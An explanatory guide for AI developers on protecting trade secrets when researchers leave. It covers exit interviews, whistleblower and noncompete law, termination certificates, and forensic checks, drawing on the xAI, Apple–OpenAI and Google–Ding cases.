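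Ling, Mercor and Scale mostly agree on what was said about deleting the files. In a post quoted in *Bay Area AI companies embroiled in trade secrets fight over claim of stolen documents*, Ling said that when Scale contacted him about the files, he asked whether he could just delete them. He said Scale asked him not to do anything with them, and he was still waiting for guidance when it sued. Mercor co-founder Surya Midha said the company had contacted Scale six days earlier, offering to have Ling destroy the files "or reach a different resolution", according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). Scale's spokesperson mentioned only the offer to destroy them, and said that this "would be destroying key evidence."

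Scale had good reason to refuse. Deleting everything could have hurt Ling as much as Scale, because the records of his drive might show when the files arrived and whether he opened or shared them. Those records are the best available test of his claim that he never used the files.

But doing nothing was bad for Scale too, because by its own account the files were on the drive of someone who now worked for a competitor and was handling the same customer's account. Scale could have asked for a neutral specialist to copy the drive and then remove the files, which would have preserved the evidence and ended Ling's access. It should have proposed this in its first message to him, before each party began waiting for the others to act.

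If Ines finds work files after she leaves, this order should protect both her and the lab:

1. She stops using the files and doesn't open, move, rename, forward or delete them. Opening a file can change the record of when someone last used it.
2. She leaves the syncing settings alone and puts off replacing the device or emptying its trash. Switching off syncing can delete the copies on a computer.
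3. She writes to the lab's legal contact with the file names, where they are and how they probably got there. She can tell her new employer that she has found old files, but she shouldn't show them to anyone there.
4. The lab replies in writing within a few days. If it expects no dispute, it tells her to delete the files, including any backups, and to confirm when she has finished.
5. If a dispute is possible, a neutral specialist copies the files and the account's activity records. Both sides agree in advance what the specialist may look at, so that her family photos stay out of it.
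6. Once both sides have confirmed in writing that the copy is complete, the specialist or Ines deletes the originals.

If the lab has already accused her of something, she should talk to her own lawyer before the third step, because neither the lab's lawyers nor her new employer's lawyers represent her.

Mimecast's instructions for accidental uploads also start with copying the files, but the copy is meant to keep the company from losing data. An employee who followed these instructions during a dispute would save the files' contents but could still destroy the account's record of what happened to the files.

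Apple and OpenAI eventually reached a version of the fifth step through the court. According to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), a judge approved an agreement on October 16, 2026, in which the defendants promised not to destroy evidence and had 14 days to submit forensic images of employees' devices and accounts that held Apple information. Apple's expert would inspect the images. The agreement made Apple's request for an injunction unnecessary but did not settle whether anyone had taken trade secrets. It came almost nine months after Liu left, and ordinary phone use can delete a lot of data in that time.

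### Chat histories as evidence

A departing employee might now have to preserve conversations with AI assistants. In November 2026 Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, sued a former senior engineer in a New York state court. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* reports Dorsia's allegation that he used a company-paid Claude account to plan his move to a rival startup, Rumor. Dorsia says the chatbot warned him that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information, and that he ignored the warning.

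If the allegation is accurate, the chat history could be unusually useful to Dorsia, because download logs can show that someone copied a file but rarely show what the person was thinking. A conversation in which he asked about the risk and got a clear answer would make it hard for him to argue that he didn't know. Such a record could also help an innocent departing employee, such as one who asked an assistant how to return old files properly.

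Paying for an account doesn't always give a lab control of it. A lab that buys and administers a workspace may be able to export the history, depending on the plan, but if it reimburses an employee for a subscription in their own name, that employee may be the only person who can open it. The lab should buy the workspace, tell staff plainly that it can read what they write there, and save any history it needs before closing a departing employee's account.

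The lab should also search Ines's chatbot history narrowly, because people ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and whether to quit. Searching for project and file names would find most of what the lab legitimately needs without anyone reading the rest.

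## The exit interview and what it may ask

Most companies hold exit interviews to find out why people quit. An AI developer also needs them for security, because a departing employee may be the only person who knows whether she has slides on a drive at home or once pasted a failing script into a personal chatbot. The interviewer has to choose words carefully, because an employer can break the law by telling a departing employee to keep quiet about too much.

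The exit interview reminds departing staff what they promised. They signed their confidentiality agreements when they joined, probably along with a dozen other forms, and may not have read them since. The lab can also use the interview to gather facts that its logs don't contain, such as whether a co-author has an old draft.

A record of the interview also makes it harder for a departing employee to claim later that she didn't know the rules. Apple is suing OpenAI under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law. People are generally liable under it only if they knew, or had reason to know, that they were taking or using a secret improperly. Chang Liu never replied to Apple's exit requests, but Apple argues that it can prove he knew or had reason to know without an interview, because his job and the agreement he signed "foreclose any defense of ignorance." That is probably right for someone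 who downloads files marked confidential after leaving. The interview matters more where an honest person could be mistaken, for example about whether a way of cleaning training data is a general skill or the lab's secret.

A record of the exit interview can help the lab show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, but only if the interview was specific. The US law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Employer Best Practices for Handling Confidential Information* (2025) cites a New York case in which the court noted that a confidentiality agreement doesn't by itself suggest that a trade secret exists, so an interview in which HR just reads the agreement aloud adds little.

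### Running the interview

If Ines leaves on Friday, Wednesday is a good day for her exit interview, since both sides then have two days to deal with anything that comes up. Someone from HR should lead, joined by a security specialist or senior researcher who knows which parts of her work are secret. Her manager can handle the handover separately, because she may want to talk about the manager in the interview. The lab's lawyers should write the script but not attend, because their presence would make a routine meeting feel like an accusation, and she might reasonably want a lawyer of her own.

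HR should bring the agreements Ines signed, including any amendments, and give her copies. HR should look for them before the meeting so it doesn't first discover during a lawsuit that any are missing. Sullivan & Cromwell advise employers to keep these agreements for at least three years.

The specialist then names the projects that remain confidential. This is difficult because a detailed list of a lab's secrets would be useful to a competitor. The specialist can name projects that Ines already knows about and describe the rest by type, such as "data mixtures for unreleased models," without writing down their contents.

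Ines also needs to hear what she can take with her. In 2018 guidance from SHRM, an association of HR professionals, the employment lawyer Robert Yonowitz suggests telling staff that "whatever you do for us is ours." That is a fair summary for files and code, but it doesn't settle whether a researcher may use what she has learned. Wherever she works next, Ines can use published research, whatever she knew before she joined, and general skills such as diagnosing a training run that keeps crashing.

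Failed experiments are the hardest case. Apple lists knowledge of approaches that its engineers tried and rejected among its trade secrets, and an AI lab could make the same claim about expensive training ideas that didn't work. Ines can't forget those ideas, and if a colleague at her next job proposes one, she can't explain what happened at her old lab. But nobody can expect her to argue for it if she believes it will fail. A sensible interviewer would raise this example and suggest that she stay out of the decision if she can.

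The questions about devices and accounts should each lead to something the lab can do.

| Question for Ines | What the lab does with the answer |
|---|---|
| Which computers, phones and drives have you used for work, including old ones? | Compares the list with the asset register and sign-in logs |
| Could work files have synced to a personal account or backup? | Agrees with her how to remove them, and asks her not to delete anything yet |
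| Which keys, shared passwords and AI agents do you know about or run? | Rotates the secrets and finds each agent a new owner |
| Have you used a personal AI assistant or note-taking app for work? | Asks her to search it for project names |
| Who outside the lab has drafts or data from you? | Decides with her manager what they may keep |
| Where are you going next? | Records the answer if she wants to give one |

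SHRM recommends asking about external email, social media and flash drives. Yonowitz advises employers to ask where the departing employee is going, so that they can preserve the computer of anyone joining a competitor. The lab can ask this, but it shouldn't press for an answer or rely on it.

The written record can fit on a page or two. It should list the date, who attended, the agreements HR showed Ines, the projects the specialist named, her answers, and any unfinished tasks, each with an owner and a deadline. Ines should get a copy and a chance to correct it. Her signature on the record only confirms that the meeting took place and that the notes are accurate. A statement that she has returned everything belongs in a separate certificate.

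### A clear reminder and an overbroad one

Both of these examples are invented. The first is clear:

> You agreed on March 3, 2024 to keep our confidential information secret, and that duty continues. For you it covers the data and settings for our unreleased models, our unpublished results and our internal code. You may work for anyone and use your general skills, published research and anything you knew before you joined. You may also report a possible violation of law or a danger to safety to a government agency without telling us, talk to a lawyer, and discuss your pay and working conditions. The attached notice explains when the law lets you disclose a trade secret.

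The second is overbroad:

> Everything you learned here is confidential, and you may not use it or discuss it with anyone. Do not say anything that could harm our reputation. If a government agency contacts you, tell our legal department before you reply. We will treat work on competing models as a breach of your agreement.

Every sentence in the overbroad version could get a California lab into legal trouble, though a nervous manager might think that version is safer because it leaves nothing out.

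### Legal limits on what a lab can say

The instruction to tell the legal department before replying to an agency is the most dangerous. Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to talk to SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The games company Activision Blizzard had separation agreements that required former staff to notify it if the SEC asked them for information. In 2023 it paid $35 million to settle an SEC case over those agreements and a separate failure in its disclosure controls. The rule also covers private companies. The same year, the SEC fined the energy company Monolith Resources $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

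The DTSA has its own protection for whistleblowers. People can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include it in a court filing under seal. Employers must describe this immunity in any contract with an employee or contractor that governs confidential information, or refer to a policy that does. An employer that omits this notice can still sue, but can't collect extra damages or attorney's fees under the DTSA from a person who never received it.

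A developer that follows ordinary HR advice can easily get the exit interview wrong. The guidance from Sullivan & Cromwell and SHRM covers reminders in some detail but does not mention whistleblowers.

A ban on discussing "everything you learned here" also covers pay and working conditions, which the National Labor Relations Act gives most employees who aren't supervisors the right to discuss with each other. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer broke the law just by offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and nondisparagement terms. The Board's majority tends to change with the presidency, so a lab should check how the current Board applies that decision. In California, a separation agreement that limits what someone can say about working conditions must state that they can still discuss unlawful acts at work.

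The sentence about competing models would fail under California's rule against noncompete clauses. Since January 2024, California has also barred employers from trying to enforce these clauses, wherever the employee signed them. Sullivan & Cromwell recommends reminding people after the interview of any noncompete they signed when hired. A San Francisco lab that did this for someone who signed in New York could be breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most noncompetes nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court struck down its rule before it took effect. The agency dropped its appeal in September 2025.

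A confidentiality clause can amount to a noncompete if it covers too much. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce terms so broad that they would have kept a trader from working in his field at all. If everything a departing researcher had learned about training models were confidential, she could hardly train them anywhere else.

#### Reports about AI risks

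Most of these protections depend on a suspected violation of law, but a lab could do something very dangerous that no law forbids. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars developers of the largest models from using a policy or contract to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report such a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it.

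The law protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ines, who trains models, may not qualify, though a colleague who tests them for dangerous abilities should. Because the definition refers to employees, it may not cover someone who speaks up a year after leaving. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

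A lab can remove the doubt by promising everyone who leaves the same protection, as the clear reminder above does. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would protect a wider group, including contractors, and stop employers from using agreements to waive those rights.

The interviewer should ask Ines whether she has safety concerns she wants to raise with the lab, and tell her whom to contact if she thinks of one later. The interviewer shouldn't ask whether she has already contacted a regulator, because she might take the question as a threat and the lab doesn't need the answer to close her accounts.

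### OpenAI's exit papers in 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a release. Vox first reported on May 17 of that year that the release barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the ban existed. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, declined to sign and expected that to cost him about $1.7 million, according to The New York Times.

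Sullivan & Cromwell point out that new promises need consideration, meaning something of value in return. In return for theirs, OpenAI offered to let departing staff keep their vested equity, which most of them thought they already owned.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized a day after the story appeared. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop," that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's, and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published leaked documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Letters to departing employees gave them 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity, and Altman had signed papers giving the company wide powers over that equity, though he may not have read them closely. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

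Even if Altman is right that nobody lost equity, the threat could still have worked. Someone who believes criticism will cost them most of their savings will probably keep quiet. Because nobody could mention the ban, former colleagues also couldn't easily compare notes or find a lawyer together.

Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It dropped nondisparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released people from existing ones, except where the company had made the same promise in return. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, alleging that the agreements made staff give up whistleblower awards and get permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. It published its policy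 on raising concerns that October.

Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that the company wouldn't enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic then promised in its October 2024 safety policy that no nondisparagement clause would prevent people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. These promises allow public criticism, which SB 53 doesn't protect, and cover staff whom it leaves out, though a company can change its policy more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

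### Advice to Apple employees on their way out

Apple alleges that OpenAI prepared some of its recruits for Apple's exit process before they had given notice. The complaint describes an internal document for Apple managers, marked "Need to Know," listing Apple's security steps for departing employees. Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, allegedly kept or obtained a copy after leaving Apple. According to Apple, he and his colleagues gave it to recruits who still worked at Apple, alerting them to the company's forensic checks. OpenAI staff allegedly called the document "a checklist that Tang put together."

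The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told departing Apple staff that they "won't sign anything at the exit interview," and that they should let OpenAI know "asap" if Apple asked them to. OpenAI allegedly advised them on how to avoid the "dreaded walk out," in which Apple removes a person at once instead of letting them work their notice. Apple says it found this evidence on its own work laptops.

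OpenAI answered the lawsuit publicly on August 3, 2026. It said Tan had "always been clear with the team" that they must not use other companies' confidential information, but didn't address the exit document or the advice about signing. In court, it has argued that Apple failed to "plausibly allege misappropriation" by any defendant, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). Claims Journal reports that OpenAI also says Apple is trying to keep employees from leaving for a competitor. Apple replied that the exchange of evidence would answer OpenAI's arguments for dismissal, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026).

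Bot Mutiny reports that on October 13 the judge ordered the defendants to hand over guides and scripts for interviewing Apple candidates, and allowed Apple to question Tan, Liu and Liu's former colleague Yu-Ting Peng under oath. His order repeated the allegation that OpenAI taught new hires to avoid scrutiny, but didn't decide whether it was true. By October 28 OpenAI had to disclose more about its recruitment practices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

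Some of this advice was ordinary, even if OpenAI gave all of it. A careful lawyer would also tell people not to sign an unfamiliar document on their last day, particularly after what OpenAI's departing staff had faced in 2024. But departing staff should take such a document to their own lawyer, because the new employer has different interests. Giving out a confidential document about forensic checks would be much harder to defend, since its most obvious use is to help people prepare for the checks.

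Apple also treats two opposite behaviors as evasion. It complains that recruits learned how to keep their access during a two-week notice period, and that people leaving for OpenAI failed to give two weeks' notice. These may have been different people. But leaving without notice means giving up two weeks of access, which makes little sense for someone who plans to copy files during that time.

A lab should assume that competitors already know its exit procedure. With so many former Apple employees at OpenAI, a recruit could learn most of Apple's process from colleagues. Shorebird's checklist is public, and this does no obvious harm, because closing an account works just as well when the person expects it. But the lab needs to keep the details of its monitoring secret, such as the download size that triggers an alert.

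### When someone won't attend or sign

xAI says it met with a blunt refusal. In its 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI, it alleges that a senior finance executive who had left for OpenAI answered an email about his confidentiality obligations with a crude insult. That dispute concerned how xAI runs its data centers, not model weights. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of the lawsuit, mainly because xAI had alleged too little about what OpenAI itself had done, but allowed xAI to file a new one.

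If xAI's account is accurate, the executive's insulting reply was still useful to the company, because it was good evidence that he had received the reminder. His duties came from the agreement he had already signed, so refusing to confirm them didn't end them.

The lab can handle most refusals the same way. While Ines is on the payroll, it can tell her to attend the interview during working hours. Once she has left, it usually can't make her come, but it can send the reminder, the list of projects and the questions to her personal email and home address, and keep proof of delivery. It should record that she declined without guessing why, since people skip these meetings because they are ill or upset, or because a lawyer told them to.

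The lab should not delay any of the technical steps to wait for the departing employee, and the logs and the returned laptop matter more once it can no longer ask her questions.

A lab can lawfully withhold little from departing staff. California employers can't make people sign a release to get wages they have already earned. A lab can offer severance pay it doesn't otherwise owe in exchange for a signature, but it must give the person time to consider the offer. California requires at least five business days for many separation agreements, and federal law requires at least 21 days if someone aged 40 or over is giving up age discrimination claims.

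Courts won't do much about a refusal to sign the reminder on its own either. The DTSA doesn't let a judge stop someone from taking a new job. A judge can put conditions on the job, but only with evidence that the person threatens to misuse trade secrets, and knowing the secrets isn't enough. An unsigned reminder is weak evidence, while a log showing 2,000 downloads in the person's last week would be much stronger.

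The lab can also send the new employer a short, neutral letter asking it to have Ines confirm that she has returned the lab's property and won't use its confidential information. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm that has analyzed Apple's case, advises companies to get this kind of confirmation from people they hire from competitors. The letter shouldn't accuse Ines of anything unless the lab has evidence, because she could lose the job over a false accusation and have grounds to sue.

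## Certificates that everything was returned or destroyed

On Ines's last Friday, HR asks her to sign a termination certificate, which states that she has returned or destroyed all the lab's material. The lab gets a dated statement that it can use in court. But it learns very little about its files, because someone who kept copies can sign as easily as someone who didn't.

### The clauses in xAI's form

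xAI attached its certificate to a lawsuit against Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) describes two documents. Li signed a confidentiality agreement on the day he started, February 26, 2024. It obliged him to sign a termination certificate before leaving if xAI required one, and much of the certificate repeats it.

| Clause in the certificate | What the agreement already required | What the certificate adds | What it can't show |
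|---|---|---|---|
| Past compliance | Keep xAI's information confidential during and after the job | A statement that he has complied with every term | Whether he has |
| Diligent search | No search that the complaint mentions | A statement that he has looked for documents and property | Where he looked, or for how long |
| Return of copies | Return all confidential material, with every copy | A statement that he has returned all documents, including code | Whether he kept a duplicate |
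| Deletion from personal systems | Give xAI a usable copy, then permanently delete the original | The same promise again | Whether he deletes anything, or when |
| Access to verify deletion | Give xAI access to his systems "as reasonably requested" | The same promise again | What is on a system xAI doesn't know about |

The first three clauses turn promises about the future into statements about the past. Breaking a promise to return files is a breach of contract, but knowingly lying about having returned them may be fraud. California courts can award punitive damages for fraud, which they normally can't for a breach of contract. xAI sued Li for breaching both documents and added a separate fraud claim based on the certificate.

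The search clause probably does the most good, because it prompts honest people to check. Ines may sincerely believe she kept nothing, then read that she has to search and remember the conference slides in her cloud folder. But she doesn't have to list the places she searched, so a "diligent search" could mean anything from a weekend going through old drives to a moment's thought at the HR desk.

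If she does find the slides, she can't truthfully state that she has returned everything. Yet the deletion clause assumes she may still have files at home, and the complaint mentions no deadline for handing them over. If a dispute is possible, she shouldn't delete them yet either. xAI's definition of confidential information also includes anything nonpublic that a competitor could use to the company's disadvantage, and few people who spent a year building a model could swear that their old text messages contain none of that. For these reasons, a careful person may hesitate longer before signing the form than someone who took files deliberately.

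Only the access clause would let xAI check any of the other four. It was already in the agreement, so xAI had that right before Li signed any exit paperwork. To use it, xAI needed a reason to ask, a list of his accounts and his passwords.

### From Xuechen Li's upload to xAI's lawsuit

The dates below are allegations from xAI's complaint. xAI accuses Li of stealing its "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). xAI does not say in the complaint that he took model weights.

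In the summer of 2025, xAI arranged for Li to sell about $7 million of his shares in two sales. He received the last of the money on Friday, July 25. According to xAI, that day he renamed and compressed files on his work laptop, copied them to personal storage, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned the following Monday.

| Date in 2025 | Event, as xAI alleges it | Days since the copying |
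|---|---|---|
| July 25 | Li copies the files | 0 |
| July 28 | He gives notice | 3 |
| August 1 | He works his last day and signs the certificate | 7 |
| August 11 | xAI finds the copying in a log review and sends him a demand letter; he changes the password on the account holding the files | 17 |
| August 14–15 | He meets xAI with his criminal defense lawyer and admits taking the files, in person and in a handwritten statement | 20–21 |
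| August 18 | He signs a consent to a search of his devices and accounts | 24 |
| August 28 | xAI sues | 34 |

xAI found the copying within 17 days, which was quick compared with the Apple and OpenAI cases, where suspicion took months to arise. But this was still 10 days after Li signed, and it happened in what xAI calls a routine review of logs from security software meant to detect and prevent this kind of transfer. Li resigned three days after the upload and remained an employee for four more days. If someone had checked the logs the day he resigned, xAI could have asked him about the upload before accepting his signature.

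xAI explains why nobody checked. Li's certificate, it says, induced it to let him go "without any further investigation into his conduct", and it relied on his word by "refraining from investigating him as an active threat." Its lawyers had a reason to describe it this way, since a fraud claim generally fails unless the victim relied on the lie. xAI might have skipped the check anyway. But if the statement is accurate, the certificate made xAI less safe. A company that had used no certificate at all would have had one less reason to leave the logs unread.

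*Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, advises AI companies to watch valuable employees more closely when they are selling equity, interviewing elsewhere or hinting at resignation. Selling shares alone is a weak signal, because many people at a fast-growing lab sell when they can, usually for ordinary reasons such as buying a house. A large sale followed within days by a resignation is rarer, and checking one person's uploads for the past month takes only an afternoon.

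#### What happened when xAI asked for access

After the meetings in August, Li let xAI hold two personal laptops and his phone for part of a weekend without opening them. In the consent he signed on August 18, he allowed a forensic expert to copy his devices and accounts, agreed that xAI could delete any confidential information it found, and promised not to change his passwords until at least September 15.

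xAI says the passwords he supplied did not include the one for the account that held its files. When xAI complained, his lawyer replied that Li did not remember it, although he had changed it only a week before signing. Experts examining his devices also found accounts he had not listed, some of which held xAI material. Li had by then signed three documents about the same files, and xAI still couldn't open the account it most wanted to see.

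The dispute had also become a criminal matter. The day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched Li's home, car and hotel room and took phones, computers and a flash drive, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a running account of the case by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Authorities told Li that he was the subject of a federal investigation. At the September 2 hearing on a restraining order, his lawyer argued that parts of the order could violate his right not to incriminate himself. A promise to give access is therefore weakest in the most serious cases, where the person may have a constitutional reason to refuse and the police may already have the devices.

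OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li, and he never worked there. OpenAI says it made the offer on July 28 and he accepted by August 1, while xAI says he accepted before he resigned. If OpenAI's dates are right, he could have copied the files before he had an offer.

Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order against Li on September 2, 2025, without finally deciding whether he was liable. In June 2026 she dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI without letting xAI amend it again, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports.

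### Linwei Ding's affidavit at Google

Google had used a similar document in 2023 with Linwei Ding, an engineer it already suspected. Ding worked on software for the data centers where Google trains its AI models. The files in his case were descriptions of Google's AI chips, the machines built around them and the software that runs them, rather than model weights.

According to the US Department of Justice's superseding indictment of February 2025, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He pasted their contents into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection. On December 2, 2023, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google detected the upload.

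Ding told a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no intention of leaving. On December 8 he signed what Google called a Self-Deletion Affidavit. It stated that he had searched all his devices, accounts and documents, and had "permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies" of Google's nonpublic information. He did not mention the earlier files, or that he was running a startup in China. That same day, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at his California office so that he would appear to be at work.

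Six days after the affidavit, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. He resigned on December 26. Around December 29, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as his startup's chief executive. It suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023 in his network history. On January 13, the FBI searched his first account and found more than 1,000 of Google's files still there, 36 days after the affidavit.

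Trial evidence also suggests that he made a new copy after signing. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). That would be December 13 at the earliest, five days after he stated that he no longer had any files.

Google's wording was firmer than xAI's. The passage in the indictment covers every device and account and says the deletion has already happened, but it made no difference. A search of Ding's network history would have helped. Google ran one three weeks later, but it could have done so on December 8, when it had just caught him uploading files and needed to know whether he had done it before.

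Asking Ding to delete the files himself was also risky. If he had deleted them as he said, Google might never have found out how much he took.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft verdict but threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1 the judge sentenced him to a year minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding must also pay more than $189,000 for Google's losses (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology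 for Chinese startup*, 2026). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. None of the charges concerned the affidavit, so the jury did not have to decide whether he lied in it.

### Whether signing makes people more honest

The Li and Ding cases are poor guides to how most people behave, because engineers who read the form, find an old drive at home and return it don't get indicted. Experiments on honesty oaths offer a broader test. In the largest, published as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* (2025), researchers led by Janis Zickfeld of Aarhus University had 21,506 people in the UK and US play an online game in which they could cheat on their taxes.

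*Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025) describes an experiment in which players earned real money by completing tasks and then reported how much they had earned. They could keep more by reporting less. Before reporting, most players took one of 21 oaths that a group of 44 researchers had proposed, evaluated and selected, and the rest took none. If the researchers divided the players evenly, each group had about 980 people.

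Ten of the 21 oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The other 11 produced no statistically significant improvement. Aarhus University's *A promise is not just a promise* reports Zickfeld's conclusion that carefully worded oaths can have a real effect. A lab could reasonably conclude that the wording of its certificates deserves more thought than HR usually gives it, and that badly chosen wording may have no effect.

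IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) recommends the findings to employers. They may apply to an expense claim, which an employee fills in just after promising to be honest. They apply much less well to a termination certificate, mainly because the players promised to be honest before they had a chance to cheat. Li had allegedly copied the files a week before he signed, so telling the truth would have meant confessing.

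Moving the signature to a different place on the form is unlikely to fix this. A 2012 paper reported that people were more honest when they signed at the top of a form, before filling it in, but the journal retracted it in 2021 over fabricated data. *Living #24*, from Many Co-Authors, a project in which researchers re-examine published work, reports that studies comparing signing before with signing afterwards have found no difference. These studies also changed the time of signing by only a few minutes, and a lab cannot have someone sign an exit form before they have thought about leaving.

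The stakes were also tiny, since a player who lied gained a little money from strangers and risked nothing. Someone leaving a lab may have files that could help them for years in their next job, and can end up in court for lying about them. The threat of a lawsuit might make a certificate more effective than an oath in a game, but it also gives someone who has already taken something a strong reason to hide it.

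Finally, the game measured the average honesty of thousands of ordinary people. An average gain of eight points would be excellent for a tax office, but a lab has more to lose from the one person in several hundred who means to take its code. Someone who has just erased system logs to hide an upload is unlikely to be deterred by having to sign a certificate. I expect certificates to help mostly with people who are forgetful or tempted to keep a useful notebook. That is still worth something, since there are probably far more of them.

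### Checking that files are gone

A specialist can confirm fairly reliably that someone has deleted a copy the lab knows about. If the logs show that Ines uploaded an archive to her personal cloud storage, the work would go like this:

1. List the devices and accounts she has used since she joined, starting from the lab's logs and adding what she remembers.
2. Make a forensic image of each device and save each account's activity records before anyone deletes anything.
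3. Search for the lab's files by name, by hash and by distinctive phrases, such as internal project names.
4. Follow every onward copy. If the cloud account shows that a tablet downloaded the archive, add the tablet to the list.
5. Delete the files everywhere, including from the trash, older versions and backups.
6. Search again, and record what the search covered and what nobody could open.

The third step needs all three methods. Renaming a file does not change its hash, so renaming alone would not have hidden Li's copies. Compressing files produces an archive with a different hash, but the specialist can unpack it and check the original files' hashes. Ding's PDFs would not have matched any of Google's hashes, because he had made new files from the old text. Only a search for the text itself would have found them, and even that would fail on a strongly encrypted archive without the password.

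The restraining order against Li shows what serious verification can involve. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which Judge Lin signed with changes, Li had three business days to give up his devices and accounts for up to 14 days of forensic examination. He also had to list in writing everywhere he had kept xAI's information, supply his passwords, and help reset any he had forgotten. He could not delete anything himself. He had to answer written questions under oath within seven days and sit for questioning within ten, subject to any objections he raised, including on self-incrimination. The order covered only devices and accounts he had created or used since joining xAI, and he could buy new devices as long as he moved nothing onto them.

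The order also barred him from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information. This gave xAI a great deal of power, because the order set no test for when xAI had to give that confirmation, and a company that has lost its code to a competitor's recruit has little reason to hurry. The main limit was that the order expired on October 7 unless the court or the parties extended it. A neutral examiner with a fixed list of searches would have been fairer to Li and just as useful to xAI.

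#### Why nobody can prove there is no copy

Unlike a laptop, a file may still be in Ines's possession after she returns it. Deleting it from her cloud storage doesn't delete a copy on a flash drive, and a search covers only the places somebody thought to check. xAI kept finding accounts it hadn't known about. Even an innocent person can show an examiner every device they own and still have no way to prove that they don't own another.

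A search that finds nothing can still make it much less likely that someone kept a copy, while a signed certificate barely changes the odds. As an invented example, suppose 100 people leave with unusual transfers in their logs, and 20 of them kept a copy. Of those 20, 19 sign the certificate, as do 78 of the other 80. Of the 97 people who signed, 19 still have a copy, which is about one in five, roughly the same as before anyone signed. Now suppose a forensic search would catch 16 of the 20. Of the 84 people who pass, four still have a copy, or one in 21.

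A false certificate may never be detected, because a competitor's language models may not reveal that it has a hidden copy. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case, *WeRide v. Kun Huang*, in which a self-driving car company persuaded a court with evidence from a rival's product. The rival had demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after a WeRide employee's last day, and an expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time. This is harder to show with language models because every lab constantly releases new abilities, and Beck Reed Riden doubts that an outsider could trace one of them to a particular stolen file.

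### A certificate worth signing

Counihan and colleagues recommend combining sworn certificates with device recovery, log checks and forensic reviews of accounts. The lab should read the logs first, ask the departing employee about anything odd, and request a signature only after it has the answers. A sworn certificate adds little by itself, as Ding's affidavit showed.

The lab could also replace most of the standard wording with facts that it can check. This example is invented:

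> On Tuesday and Wednesday I searched my phone, my home computer, my personal cloud storage and my chatbot history. I found a folder of plots and slides in the cloud storage, and I have not changed or deleted it. I have not searched an old backup drive, which is at my parents' house. I know of no other copies.

Ines can sign this truthfully, which she couldn't do with a statement that she has returned everything. The lab can then tell her what to do with the folder and ask her to check the drive by a set date. It would confirm the deletion in writing once she has finished.

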